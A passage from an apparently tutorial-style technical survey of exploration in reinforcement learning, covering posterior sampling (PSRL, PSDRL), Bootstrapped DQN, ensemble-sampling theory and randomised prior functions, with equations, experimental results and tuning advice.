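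PSRL's guarantees also require exact samples from the posterior and an exact solution of each sampled model. Nobody can compute the exact posterior over the weights of a large network, and planning with a learned model is approximate. Goo and Hong leave both kinds of approximation to future work. The Bayesian bounds further assume that the prior describes the environments the agent will meet, but a distribution over random initial weights hardly reflects considered beliefs about an environment such as a video game. For RLSVI, the match between noisy fitting and posterior sampling depends on the regression being linear and solved to its minimum, and a deep network trained by gradient descent on a limited replay buffer meets neither condition.

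Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions and have exact posteriors, extend the theory to continuous states without neural networks. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) bounds the Bayesian regret of PSRL by order H√(γT), up to logarithmic factors, where γ is the expected information the agent gains about the environment's dynamics over T steps. The bound assumes that the reward function is known, that the noise is normal and of known size, and that the agent can compute an optimal policy for every sampled model, which remains hard in continuous control.

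### PSDRL: sampling a deep environment model

*Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sasso, Conserva and Rauber, 2023) introduced PSDRL, an agent that samples learned models of Atari games. One network compresses each 64 × 64 image into a latent state of 1,536 numbers. Another predicts the next latent state and the reward from the current latent state, an action and a memory of earlier steps. A third predicts whether the episode has ended. Planning with latent states takes much less computation than predicting whole images.

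PSDRL is Bayesian only about the last layer of the prediction network. It treats the earlier layers as a fixed set of features and applies linear regression to their output. For each predicted quantity, the posterior over the last-layer weights is normal, with covariance Σ and mean μ given by

Σ⁻¹ = I/σ_w² + ΦᵀΦ/σ²  and  μ = ΣΦᵀt/σ²

Each row of Φ holds the features of one stored transition, t lists the values to predict, σ_w² is the prior variance of the weights, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. Drawing one set of weights gives one environment model. This takes little compute, but it doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the features are right.

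Because the features change during training, PSDRL must recompute the posterior from its replay buffer, which holds only the latest 100,000 transitions, so older experience drops out of the posterior. To preserve some of it, PSDRL keeps a single value network and continues training it on each newly sampled model. Sasso and colleagues also tried starting a new value network for every sample. That version learned more slowly, even with four times as many training iterations per sample and about 60% more computation.

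The retained network creates a problem because posterior sampling needs behaviour to change sharply when the sample changes. PSDRL therefore chooses each action by looking one step ahead in the current sampled model and adding the predicted reward to the discounted value of the predicted next state. It draws a new model every 1,000 steps (every 250 early in training), even mid-episode, so a long episode may use several models.

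Sasso and colleagues compared PSDRL with three other agents on 55 Atari games, with one million steps per game. DreamerV2 plans with a learned model but does not sample from a posterior. Bootstrapped DQN with prior functions and Successor Uncertainties both sample value functions. Scores are averaged over all of training, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a professional player.

| Agent | Median score | Mean score | Hours per game |
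|---|---|---|---|
| PSDRL | 23% | 58% | 8.5 |
| DreamerV2 | 18% | 100% | 11.1 |
| Bootstrapped DQN with prior functions | 7% | 0% | 8.9 |
| Successor Uncertainties | 0% | 21% | 5.7 |

PSDRL learned faster than the value-sampling agents in almost all of the games, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling, because PSDRL also plans with a model. A better test kept the architecture and replaced posterior sampling with epsilon-greedy exploration. In Freeway, where rewards are sparse, PSDRL quickly learned the best policy. An epsilon-greedy version that explored for longer learned it much more slowly, and one that stopped exploring early settled on a worse policy. Sampling therefore helped, but PSDRL still scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Sasso and colleagues suggest that the hardest games need larger buffers, more planning and less frequent resampling.

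### What speaks for each choice

Sampled models are the better choice when real experience is hard to collect and the builder knows something about how the environment works. A prior over transitions, such as "this door never opens without the key", is easier to state than a prior over long-run values. Planning also lets the agent learn more from each observation, and what it has learned about transitions remains valid if the reward function changes. For a problem with a few hundred states, PSRL is simple to implement and has the strongest theoretical support. Language models can also carry out its steps.

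With neural networks, a disadvantage of sampled models is the computation needed for planning. PSDRL makes 750 updates to its value network each time it draws a model, whereas an agent with an ensemble of value networks only switches to another member. A learned model can also miss small details that affect reward. In Beam Rider, PSDRL's compressed images made it hard to tell enemies apart, and it scored 779, compared with 2,091 for Bootstrapped DQN. PSDRL also assumes that the environment is deterministic.

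Sampled value functions avoid these problems and need only modest changes to an existing DQN agent. However, the spread of sampled values reflects the training procedure as well as the agent's uncertainty, because each network learns from targets that are themselves uncertain. Value functions are the natural first choice for a builder who already has a working DQN and a fast simulator.

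## Training an ensemble of value networks with bootstrapped DQN

RLSVI draws a new Q-function by fitting all the stored data again with fresh noise. A deep network can need millions of updates to fit its data, so repeating the fit before every episode is impractical. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) instead trained several Q-functions in parallel and had the agent act on a randomly chosen one in each episode. Their agent, Bootstrapped DQN, is named after the bootstrap, a standard statistical method for measuring uncertainty.

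### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary if someone collected the data again. A statistician with n data points draws n of them at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and recomputes the estimate on this resample. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of estimates, which serves as a rough posterior.

In the earlier example, a risky action gave rewards of 10, 0, 0 and 0, and a known alternative gave 4. A resample of those four results averages more than 4 only if it contains the 10 at least twice, which happens 26% of the time. An agent that acted on a fresh resample in each episode would therefore retry the risky action in 26% of episodes, compared with 34% under PSRL.

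The bootstrap cannot represent an outcome that is missing from the data. If the risky action had given a reward of 0 all four times, every resample would average 0 and the agent would never try it again. PSRL, with its uniform prior, would still retry it in about 8% of episodes. This weakness is serious when rewards are sparse. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) reports that an agent relying on resampling alone failed on Deep Sea at N = 20, because its early data contained no reward to resample.

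Neural networks reduce the problem because they start from random weights. Two networks that fit the same data can still give different predictions for actions the agent has never tried, so random initialisation acts as a crude prior.

### The algorithm

Bootstrapped DQN has K output branches, or heads, on top of shared convolutional layers. Each head outputs its own set of Q-values and counts as one ensemble member. Training runs as follows:

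1. At the start of an episode, pick one member k at random, with equal probability for each.
2. Until the episode ends, take the action with the highest Q-value according to member k.
3. Store every transition in a common replay buffer, together with a mask of K numbers that sets how heavily each member trains on it.
4. At regular intervals, draw a batch from the buffer and update every member towards its own target, multiplying the member's error by its entry in the mask.
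5. Less often, copy the current network into the frozen target network.

The target for member k is

y_k = r + γ Q_k⁻(s′, a*)

Here a* is the action with the highest value in state s′ under member k's current network, and Q_k⁻ is the frozen copy of the same member. This method, called Double DQN, chooses the next action with the current network and values it with the frozen copy, which reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate values.

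The mask resamples the data as they arrive by setting how many times each transition counts for each ensemble member. In an ordinary bootstrap resample of n points, the number of copies of each point follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability 1/n. For large n this is nearly a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so masks drawn from that distribution approximate the standard bootstrap. Each member is trained without about 37% of the data.

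A simpler mask gives each member a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise. At p = 0.5, this is the "double-or-nothing" bootstrap. After rescaling, each data point counts twice or not at all, so its weight has the same mean and variance as under the Poisson mask. At p = 1, every member trains on all the data, so there is no bootstrapping. Osband and colleagues drew one mask per episode in their experiments, so each member trained on either the whole episode or none of it.

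Separate targets let the members' estimates differ in long-run value as well as immediate reward. Suppose the agent has reached the middle of a corridor and has never tried moving right from there. If one member happens to give that move a higher value than the alternative, its own targets pass the high value back towards the starting state over many updates. When the agent next acts on that member, it heads for the middle of the corridor and tries the move. With a common target, all members would learn the same long-run value from the same transition.

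Ten members are usually enough for one such step. If each independently has a 50% chance of overrating the untried move, the chance that all ten underrate it is 1 in 1,024. No member has to start with the correct policy for the whole corridor, which would be exponentially unlikely.

### Choosing the settings

Osband and colleagues tried several ensemble sizes on the Atari game Breakout. Larger ensembles learned faster, but a small one gave most of the benefit, and they used K = 10. In small test problems, larger ensembles were more reliable. Later methods have mostly used similar sizes. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) lists the largest ensemble reported for each of 16 methods; the sizes it gives range from 2 to 50, and 10 is the most common. However, many of these methods take the lowest estimate in the ensemble to avoid overestimating the value of actions, so their sizes are weak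 evidence about how many members exploration needs.

In the Atari network, each head has a hidden layer of 512 units and an output layer. Based on the layer sizes, the shared convolutional layers have only about 78,000 weights, while each head has about 1.6 million, so sharing saves little memory. However, it reduces the computation needed to evaluate all ten members from about 93 million multiplications with separate networks to about 24 million.

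Sharing layers makes the heads less diverse, because they all depend on the same features. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, varied the number of members and of shared layers on four Atari games. With fewer members or more shared layers, individual members scored higher, but their preferred actions became more alike, and majority voting improved the score less. The difference in running time was modest. Training for 200 million frames took about 2 days for a single agent, 3 days for ten members with three shared layers, and 3.5 days for ten separate networks.

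Every head sends a gradient into the shared layers, so using ten heads raises the effective learning rate there. Osband and colleagues found that this could make the agent settle early on a mediocre policy. Dividing the gradients by K, the number of heads, gave the best final scores but slowed early learning.

They measured that slowdown on 14 games, using a normalised score of the rewards collected during the first 20 million frames. The unscaled version averaged 0.62, the scaled version 0.41 and their DQN 0.35. Scaling the gradients is therefore the better choice when only the final policy matters, but leaving them unscaled may be better if the agent has to collect rewards while it learns.

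A member whose mask keeps only a fraction p of the data needs 1/p times as many updates to get the same amount of training. Halving p therefore doubles the computation, which would be worthwhile only if the masks improved exploration.

### Why the masks made no difference on Atari

In Osband and colleagues' Atari tests, the agent performed about equally well at every mask probability they tried, and every version beat DQN. They therefore used p = 1 for the main experiments, so the best-known results for Bootstrapped DQN come from an agent that did no bootstrapping. They called the finding strange and offered four possible reasons:

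- Each member has its own target network, so the same transition can push two members in different directions.
- Atari games are deterministic, so the data contain no noise for resampling to expose.
- Deep networks with different initial weights are likely to generalise differently even where they agree on the data.
- DQN learns so slowly that even at p = 0.5 each member would probably see nearly the same experience.

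Research on ordinary prediction tasks supports the explanation that random initial weights make the networks differ. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) compared ensembles of image classifiers and found that random initialisation alone gave higher average accuracy than resampling, which removed over a third of the distinct examples from each network's training data. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) found that random initial weights and shuffled data were enough, and that resampling made performance worse. These ensembles had no target networks, so separate targets can't be the whole explanation for the differences between networks.

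*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) suggests why initialisation has such a strong effect. Networks that start from different random weights tend to reach distinct solutions, which compute different functions. Sampling around a single trained network produced less varied predictions.

Masks are still necessary when outcomes are noisy. If ten members all train to convergence on the results 10, 0, 0 and 0, they will all value the risky action at 2.5, and none will retry it while the alternative yields 4. With masks, some members would train on the 10 more often relative to the zeros and value the action more highly. Osband and colleagues found that resampling was essential for meaningful uncertainty estimates when they fitted networks to 20 noisy data points.

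For a deterministic simulator, p = 1 is a sensible default. Lin and colleagues found that masking with p = 0.75 lowered performance in their Atari experiments. When rewards or transitions are random and data are scarce, the builder should compare p = 1 with p = 0.5, or add separate noise to each member's rewards, as RLSVI does. In either case, much of the diversity still comes from initial weights that were not chosen to represent prior beliefs, so later agents add a fixed prior function to each member.

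### The 2016 experiments

Osband and colleagues first tested deep exploration on a chain of N states. The agent starts near the left end, where a small reward is available, and a much larger reward lies at the right end. Each episode lasts N + 9 steps, and the best possible return is 10. An agent passed the test if it achieved that return in 100 episodes within a limit of 2,000.

Agents without deep exploration should need at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average, which is 611 at N = 20 and 524,387 at N = 30. The comparison included three such agents, all with the same network architecture as Bootstrapped DQN:

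| How the agent acts | Result on long chains |
|---|---|
| Follows one random member for the whole episode | Learning time grows gradually with N |
| Picks a new random member at every step | Fails |
| Takes the majority vote of all members | Fails |
| Follows a single Q-function with epsilon-greedy | Fails |

The two ensemble agents that failed trained their members the same way as Bootstrapped DQN, so the difference must come from how they chose actions. An agent that switches members at every step keeps abandoning its plan. A majority vote overrules the few members whose value estimates favour the unexplored end, even though the agent can only find out whether one of them is right by acting on it.

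The results also depended on how the networks generalised. In the main tests, the input marked every position up to the agent's own, so neighbouring states had similar inputs. When the input marked only the agent's current position, two of ten runs failed to learn the best policy within 2,000 episodes.

In a harder version of the chain, the move to the right failed half the time. Bootstrapped DQN's regret over 2,000 episodes was similar to PSRL's, although PSRL received an explicit table of states and Bootstrapped DQN did not. UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm, did much worse, and its regret seemed to grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

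The Atari experiments used ten ensemble members, p = 1 and 200 million frames for each of 49 games. Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than DQN with epsilon-greedy, and running it took less than 20% longer. The gain was mainly in learning speed. In the published table of best scores, Bootstrapped DQN beat the team's own DQN on 24 games, lost on 24 and tied on one. For example, it scored 855 against DQN's 437 on Breakout, but 9,083 against 19,184 on Seaquest.

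These comparisons do not isolate the effect of posterior sampling. During training, the Atari agent also took random actions, with ε falling from 1 to 0.01 over the first million steps. At evaluation, it chose actions by majority vote of its ten members, and Lin and colleagues later traced most of the benefit in many games to that vote. The chain results are therefore better evidence for deep exploration than the Atari averages.

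The results on Montezuma's Revenge were more direct evidence of better exploration. Bootstrapped DQN found the first key after 20 million frames, whereas DQN obtained no reward in 200 million. But the agent did not properly learn from finding it, and its best evaluation score was 100, compared with 4,753 for a human player.

The replay settings may help explain the failure. The buffer held the latest million transitions, and the agent drew 32 of them after every four steps, so it trained on each transition about eight times before discarding it. Even when exploration reaches a rare success, eight updates are very few for learning the long sequence of moves that led to it. Osband and colleagues suggested prioritised replay, which draws transitions more often when the network predicts them badly.

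### What a small ensemble leaves out

An ensemble replaces the posterior with K samples. If the posterior gives some hypothesis a probability q, then K independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − q)^K. For a hypothesis with a probability of 1%, the chances are:

| Members | Chance that no member holds the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

Exact posterior sampling also misses this hypothesis in most episodes, but it draws a new sample each time. If the probability stayed at 1%, the agent would act on the hypothesis once every 100 episodes on average. An ensemble keeps the same ten members and updates them. If none of them represents the hypothesis, the agent can't act on it until training changes one of them to represent it.

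A small ensemble can also explore too much. With ten equally likely members, the agent follows each in 10% of episodes. If one of them represents the hypothesis with 1% probability, the agent acts on it ten times as often as it should, until the data correct that member.

How much this matters depends on the task. In the corridor, the agent needs at least one member to overestimate the value of the next untried move, which is likely with ten members. The danger is greater when only a rare, specific combination of beliefs would lead the agent to take the right action.

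### How many members the theory requires

Theorists have studied this question mainly in linear bandits, where each option's expected reward is a weighted sum of its d known features, with unknown weights. *Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) gave the method its general form. Each ensemble member is a noisy fit like those in RLSVI, except that it keeps the same prior draw and the same noise on each past reward.

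If the actions were fixed in advance, the ensemble members would be independent samples from the exact posterior. But the agent uses the members to choose its actions, so the noise in one member affects the data that all of them train on, and this feedback makes the method hard to analyse.

Lu and Van Roy claimed that the required number of members grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022) found a mistake in the proof in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*. The proof compared ensemble sampling with the actions that Thompson sampling would choose given the ensemble's data, but Thompson sampling would have gathered different data. Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári (2023) report in *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* that Lu and Van Roy have confirmed the flaw.

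Qin and colleagues proved a correct bound, but matching Thompson sampling's rate took a number of members proportional to the number of steps. An ensemble that large has no advantage, since an agent with one member per step could use a fresh sample each time. Janz and colleagues brought the required number of members back to logarithmic in the number of steps, but with a weaker regret bound. Two papers from 2026 removed this trade-off. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) matched Thompson sampling's regret rate, and *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) did so with fewer members.

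In the table, A is the number of options and T is the number of steps. The entries omit constant factors, and the regret column also omits logarithmic factors.

| Result | Members | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, 2022 | AT/d | √(dT), averaged over the prior |
| Janz and colleagues, 2023 | d log T | d^2.5 √T |
| Janz and colleagues, 2026 | d log T | d^1.5 √T |
| Hwang and Oh, 2026 | d log d + d log log T | d^1.5 √T |
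| Thompson sampling | – | d^1.5 √T |

Hwang and Oh reduced the number of ensemble members by redrawing every member's accumulated noise whenever the data have made the estimate about twice as precise in some direction. Ignoring constants, their formula gives about 49 members for d = 10 and T = 1,000,000 steps, compared with 138 for d log T. Redrawing also gives the ensemble another chance to include a plausible hypothesis that it missed.

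The ensemble can't be much smaller than the number of features. Janz and colleagues prove that with half as many members as features, or fewer, regret can grow in proportion to the number of steps. For example, suppose there are two features and one member, the options are all the directions on a map, and the member's initial weights point east. The agent goes east, and the result can only strengthen, weaken or reverse its preference for east. It never tries north or south, however long it runs. In general, the agent only explores combinations of its members' initial directions.

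These theorems do not give a usable number for K. The 2026 proof by Janz and colleagues assumes at least 2,000 d log(T/δ) members for d features and T steps, where δ sets the allowed probability of failure. For ten features, 1,000 steps and δ = 0.01, that is about 230,000 members. Much smaller ensembles can work well in practice. Lu and Van Roy tested them on a bandit with 100 options, where rewards came from a single artificial neuron with 100 inputs. Ten members beat the best-tuned epsilon-greedy agent, and 50 reduced regret much further.

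The linear theory is even less precise for deep networks. If the 512 hidden units in each Atari head were treated as fixed features, the theory would suggest at least 256 members, far more than the usual ten. But the heads start with different features and change them during training, so the argument about fixed directions does not directly apply. In linear problems, exact Thompson sampling is available and takes less computation, and Janz and colleagues regard the linear case as a test of whether ensemble sampling is sound at all.

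The theory suggests that the ensemble should grow with the number of independent ways the agent could be wrong, and that longer training alone requires few extra members. A builder can run Deep Sea on increasingly large grids with ten members, then with twenty. If the larger ensemble solves grids that the smaller one can't, ten members are too few for that test, and probably for a real task that requires equally deep exploration.

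## Giving each ensemble member its own prior

Adding members to an ensemble helps only if they disagree about what the agent hasn't seen, and when rewards are sparse they can easily come to agree. Suppose an agent has run for a thousand episodes without receiving any reward. A network that outputs zero everywhere fits the training data and every resample of it perfectly. Random initial weights make the members differ at first, but each update that moves a member's output towards zero in a visited state tends to do the same in similar unvisited states. Once every member predicts zero everywhere, their agreement can't be distinguished from knowledge that there is no reward to find, and the agent stops exploring.

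In their 2018 paper on randomised prior functions, Osband and colleagues show the same effect in a small regression problem. The data are 11 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. The value is 5 at the rightmost point and 0 at the others. An ensemble whose members differed only in their initial weights fitted the points exactly and showed almost no uncertainty anywhere. A bootstrapped ensemble was uncertain to the right of the data, because a resample omits the last point about 35% of the time. It showed almost no uncertainty to the left, where every nearby value was zero.

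### Adding a fixed random network

Their remedy gives each ensemble member k a second network, p_k, whose random weights never change. This is the member's prior function, and the member's Q-value is the sum of both networks' outputs:

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + β p_k(s, a)

Training adjusts only f_k. The prior scale β sets how strongly the prior function affects the sum. The training target uses the same sum, with a frozen copy of f_k. The rest of the agent is Bootstrapped DQN, and each transition has a 50% chance of entering a given member's training data.

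Suppose one member's prior function contributes 0.3 in a state the agent visits often and 0.8 in a state it has never visited. If the target in the familiar state is 0, f_k learns to output −0.3 there. Because it generalises, f_k may also output about −0.3 in the unvisited state, which leaves a value of about 0.5. When the agent next follows this member, it heads for the unvisited state. If it finds no reward there, f_k learns to output −0.8 in that state, and the value falls to 0, so the agent is no longer drawn to it.

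The prior functions vary around zero, but the agent takes the action with the highest value, so on average the priors make unfamiliar states look attractive. If the action values are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest averages 0.56 with two actions and 1.8 with 18. The agent therefore keeps seeking out new states even if it has never received a reward.

### Why the method is exact for linear models

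For linear models with normally distributed noise, a version of this procedure draws exact samples from the posterior. The reasoning is the same as for RLSVI's noisy fits, and an example with one unknown number, θ, shows that it also covers a fixed added function. In this example, θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and three observations, each equal to θ plus normal noise of variance 1, sum to 6. The prior and the three observations each contribute a precision (one divided by the variance) of 1, so the posterior has precision 4, variance 1/4 and mean 6/4 = 1.5.

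With m a random draw from the prior and z fresh noise of variance 1 for each observation y, the RLSVI fit is the θ̃ that minimises

Σ(y + z − θ̃)² + (θ̃ − m)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ̃ = (6 + z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + m) / 4

The noise terms and m all average zero, so the mean of θ̃ is 1.5. They are four independent terms of variance 1, so their sum has variance 4. Dividing the sum by 4 divides its variance by 16, so the variance of θ̃ is 4/16 = 0.25. A sum of independent normal variables is normal, so θ̃ has exactly the posterior distribution.

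This version pulls the estimate towards m. To get the version with a fixed function, write θ̃ = m + w, keep m fixed and train only w, minimising

Σ(y + z − m − w)² + w²

The solution is w = (6 + z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − 3m) / 4, and adding m gives the same θ̃ as before. Here m corresponds to the prior function and w to the trained network.

Leaving out either source of randomness makes the spread too small:

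| What varies between fits | Variance after three observations | Variance before any |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and prior draw | 4/16 = 0.25 | 1 |
| Prior draw only | 1/16 = 0.06 | 1 |
| Noise only | 3/16 = 0.19 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

For an action the agent has never tried, all the spread comes from the prior draw. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) extends the exact result to noise that varies between inputs. It also proves the result in the last row, that members with neither kind of randomness all reach the same fit in linear regression, whatever their initial weights.

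### Why the proof does not cover deep networks

As with RLSVI, the proof assumes a linear model fitted to the single minimum of its loss. A deep network's loss has many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on the initial weights, the optimiser and when training stops. The deep agent also replaces Gaussian noise with resampling and does not explicitly penalise the size of f_k. Osband and colleagues describe the linear result as a sanity check.

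The proof does not show how much of the prior function remains where there are no data. In a linear model, the observations determine exactly how far w should cancel m at every other input. In a deep network, this depends on how f_k generalises. The members agree too early if f_k learns to cancel the prior function everywhere after training on a few states, but every new video game screen looks unknown if f_k cancels it only in the exact states it was trained on.

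Ensemble members can agree prematurely even when each has its own prior. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2026) shows this with ensembles fitted to three tight clusters of points on a line. The prior functions were the usual random networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. These functions were almost straight lines over the test range, so cancelling them at the clusters largely cancelled them in between, and the uncertainty there collapsed. The paper recommends priors defined by smoothness instead.

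### The 2018 experiments

Osband and colleagues tested the method on Deep Sea, which they call a chain, at sizes from N = 5 to N = 60. Each ensemble had 20 networks with 20 hidden units each, and the agents trained for up to 500,000 episodes. The comparison included a bootstrapped ensemble with no prior, one with a penalty on distance from the initial weights, and one with added prior functions. All three did much better than epsilon-greedy, but only the ensemble with added prior functions kept learning on the large grids.

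Its learning time grew roughly as N³, so doubling the grid size multiplied the number of episodes by about eight. With random play, doubling the grid size squares the number of episodes. The test for having learned was lenient, because an agent passed once its average regret per episode fell below 0.9, which requires only about 9% of the available reward. The results therefore mainly show how long the agents took to find the treasure.

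Osband and colleagues also tested DQN with an exploration bonus proportional to 1/√n, where n is the exact visit count. At every bonus size they tried, this version scaled much worse than the ensemble with prior functions.

The second task was cartpole swing-up, in which the agent moves a cart to swing a hanging pole upright. The agent earned a reward only while the pole was nearly vertical and slow-moving and the cart was near the centre, and it lost 0.1 for each step on which it moved the cart. Moving without success therefore scored worse than doing nothing, which scored zero. Only the ensemble with prior functions learned to balance the pole. DQN, the ensemble without priors and D4PG, then a leading algorithm for continuous control, never earned a positive reward. The state consists of continuous positions and speeds, so the method does not depend on a small grid of separate states.

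The last test was Montezuma's Revenge, with three runs at each of several prior scales. The underlying agent already used prioritised replay, which the 2016 Bootstrapped DQN paper had suggested for this game. Adding prior functions still changed the agent's behaviour qualitatively, and Osband and colleagues concluded that these priors can be critical to exploration. Varying the prior scale isolates the effect of the priors better than comparing different algorithms would, but three runs per scale on one game are limited evidence.

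Later results are mixed. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* reran the method with 20 members on Deep Sea at N = 20. The ensemble took 5,210 episodes on average to settle on the best policy, while ordinary DQN failed in all ten runs of 10,000 episodes. Diaz-Bone and colleagues removed all rewards and measured how much of each environment an agent visited. An ensemble with prior functions did well in a spiral maze but helped little on a 50 × 50 Deep Sea grid or with a simulated running robot. The 50 × 50 Deep Sea runs may have been too short at 10,000 episodes. If learning time grows as N³, the 5,210 episodes at N = 20 would become about 81,000 at N = 50.

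The prior functions take little compute because they need no training. In the Deep Sea rerun, an agent with 20 trained networks and 20 prior networks took 1.05 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.38 for DQN. In large models, the ensemble can be limited to the final layers. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a reward model, trained on human feedback, with about nine billion parameters. The 100 small prior networks and 100 larger trainable ones added to it make up a very small share of the total parameters.

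### Why penalising changes to the weights worked worse

In the linear derivation, pulling the estimate towards a random draw gave the same result as adding a fixed random function. In the Deep Sea experiments, penalizing distance from the initial weights helped the ensemble little or not at all, however strong the penalty, while the ensemble with added random functions solved much larger grids.

Osband and colleagues suggest that the number of weights is a major reason. A network has far more weights than outputs, so a small movement in the weights can change the outputs greatly. Suppose an output is the sum of 10,000 weights. Raising each weight by 0.0001 changes the output by 1, but the squared distance from the initial weights is only 0.0001. The penalty barely increases, yet the change in output may be enough to remove the member's initial optimism about an unseen state. Strengthening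 the penalty makes it harder to fit the observed rewards. When the prior is a separate function added to the trained network's output, training can't change it. To cancel the prior in an unseen state, the trained network would have to output the prior's negative there without any data from that state.

Another reason they give is that, under the penalty, the initial weights both express the prior and serve as the starting point for gradient descent, which works well only if the weights are a suitable size. Making the initial weights larger to express more uncertainty can therefore make training worse. With a separate prior network, increasing β expresses more uncertainty without changing the trained network's initialisation.

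Both explanations are hypotheses, and they are arguments against penalising distance between weights, not against penalties in general. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) analyses a method that penalises the distance between the learned function and a random initial function, rather than between their weights. The method searches for the highest point of an unknown function, a task closer to a bandit problem than to Deep Sea.

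### Choosing the prior scale

As in the linear case, the prior's scale should make its draws vary as much as the true values plausibly could. The regret bound that Osband and colleagues prove for RLSVI in their paper on randomised value functions uses a generous prior. At the smallest prior weight the bound allows, each value has a prior mean of H and a prior standard deviation of H, where H is the largest possible return over H steps. Random prior networks usually have a mean of about zero, so they rely on their spread to make some members optimistic.

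The effect of β depends on the prior network's architecture and inputs, because these affect the spread of a random network's outputs. Osband and colleagues settled on β = 10 for Deep Sea, where the treasure is worth 1. If the prior networks use the standard Glorot initialisation, which makes weights smaller in layers with more inputs and outputs, their outputs on a 20 × 20 grid have a standard deviation of only about 0.07. Multiplying by 10 raises this to 0.7, which is comparable to the treasure. On a 60 × 60 grid, the same β gives a standard deviation of only 0.2. A builder should therefore measure the spread of the prior networks' outputs over states from a few random episodes, then choose β so that the scaled spread matches the range of plausible returns.

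The prior must also be large enough to outweigh the cost of exploring. Suppose a new state is 100 moves away, each move costs 0.1, and γ = 0.99. The discounted cost of the trip is 6.3, and a value at the end of it counts for only 0.37 of its size, so a member has to overrate the new state by more than 17. If the members' values there are normal around zero, the chance that at least one of ten does so is:

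| Standard deviation of the members' values | Chance that at least one of ten makes the trip worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 17 | about 80% |

When β is too small, the agent stops exploring too early. In cartpole swing-up, agents with small values of β soon learned to keep the cart still and scored zero from then on. The return would settle at the level of doing nothing, and all the ensemble members would choose the same actions and give similar values even to states the agent has never visited. The training error may still be very low, so it wouldn't reveal the problem.

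When β is too large, learning is slow. Osband and colleagues found that the effect of large values took longer to fade in cartpole, though they expected those agents to learn a good policy eventually. The trained network has to cancel the prior accurately before small rewards can affect the agent's choices. With a prior spread of 10, for example, a difference of 0.1 in value can affect them only once the network has cancelled about 99% of the prior. Diaz-Bone and colleagues point out that changes in the prior between successive states also act like random rewards in the training target. Typical signs that β is too large are returns that stay low and erratic and members that still disagree about states the agent has visited many times.

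Some disagreement between members normally remains even on the data they were fitted to. The paper on Dirichlet process priors fitted ten-member ensembles to points on a ring and measured how much the members disagreed. Adding prior functions raised the disagreement from 0.29 to 0.54 in the empty centre, and from 0.06 to 0.14 on the ring itself, where the training points lay.

Too large a scale wastes time, but too small a scale can prevent the agent from ever finding the reward, so it is safer to start high. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried scales of 1, 3, 10 and 30 on image classification and kept the best for each problem. Changing the scale by a factor of about three at each step is a reasonable way to search. When the designer knows how the data are generated, a formula can replace the search. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a set of artificial classification problems, draws its prior functions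 from the same process that generates the data and sets their scale to 3/√τ, where the temperature τ controls how noisy the labels are.

Tuning the scale can't make up for an unsuitable prior function. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that priors improved joint predictions, which assign probabilities to several outcomes together, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. But when they corrupted a quarter of the labels in half of the classes, the priors made almost no difference, even at the best scale. They suspect that small random convolutional networks were ineffective priors for that problem.

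## Carrying uncertainty from later steps back to earlier ones

Prior functions make ensemble members disagree about states the agent has never visited. To direct exploration, the members must also disagree about the states that lead there, because those are where the agent decides whether to go.

In ordinary prediction, a model's uncertainty about an input depends mostly on how much similar data it has seen. Uncertainty about the value of a step also depends on how much the agent knows about what comes after it. An agent can take the same step ten thousand times and know exactly where it leads, but still not know what the step is worth because it has never gone further. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) therefore separates two sources of uncertainty in a learned value: whether the network trained on the state, and how uncertain its training targets were. Even an agent with a perfect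 model of the environment can have uncertain value estimates if its value network has learned from too little data.

*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a chain of states where the data contain only action a. Suppose a policy takes a in the first two states and the untried action b in the third. A network that predicts only the next state or the immediate reward is accurate in the first two states, so it shows no uncertainty there. But the policy's value is unknown even in the first state, because it depends on what happens after b.

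### Why an independent target erases uncertainty

Temporal-difference learning fits each value to a target computed from the next state. If we represent uncertainty by giving each value a mean and a variance and fit both to the distribution of the target, the usual squared error removes all the uncertainty, as Osband and colleagues prove in their paper on randomised prior functions.

Suppose state s₁ always leads to s₂ without reward or discounting, so both have the same value. Let Y, with mean μ_Y and variance σ_Y², express what the agent believes about s₂. Let X, with mean μ and variance σ², be the belief it is fitting at s₁. The expected square of X − Y equals the square of its mean plus its variance, and if X and Y are independent, their variances add:

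E[(X − Y)²] = (μ − μ_Y)² + σ² + σ_Y²

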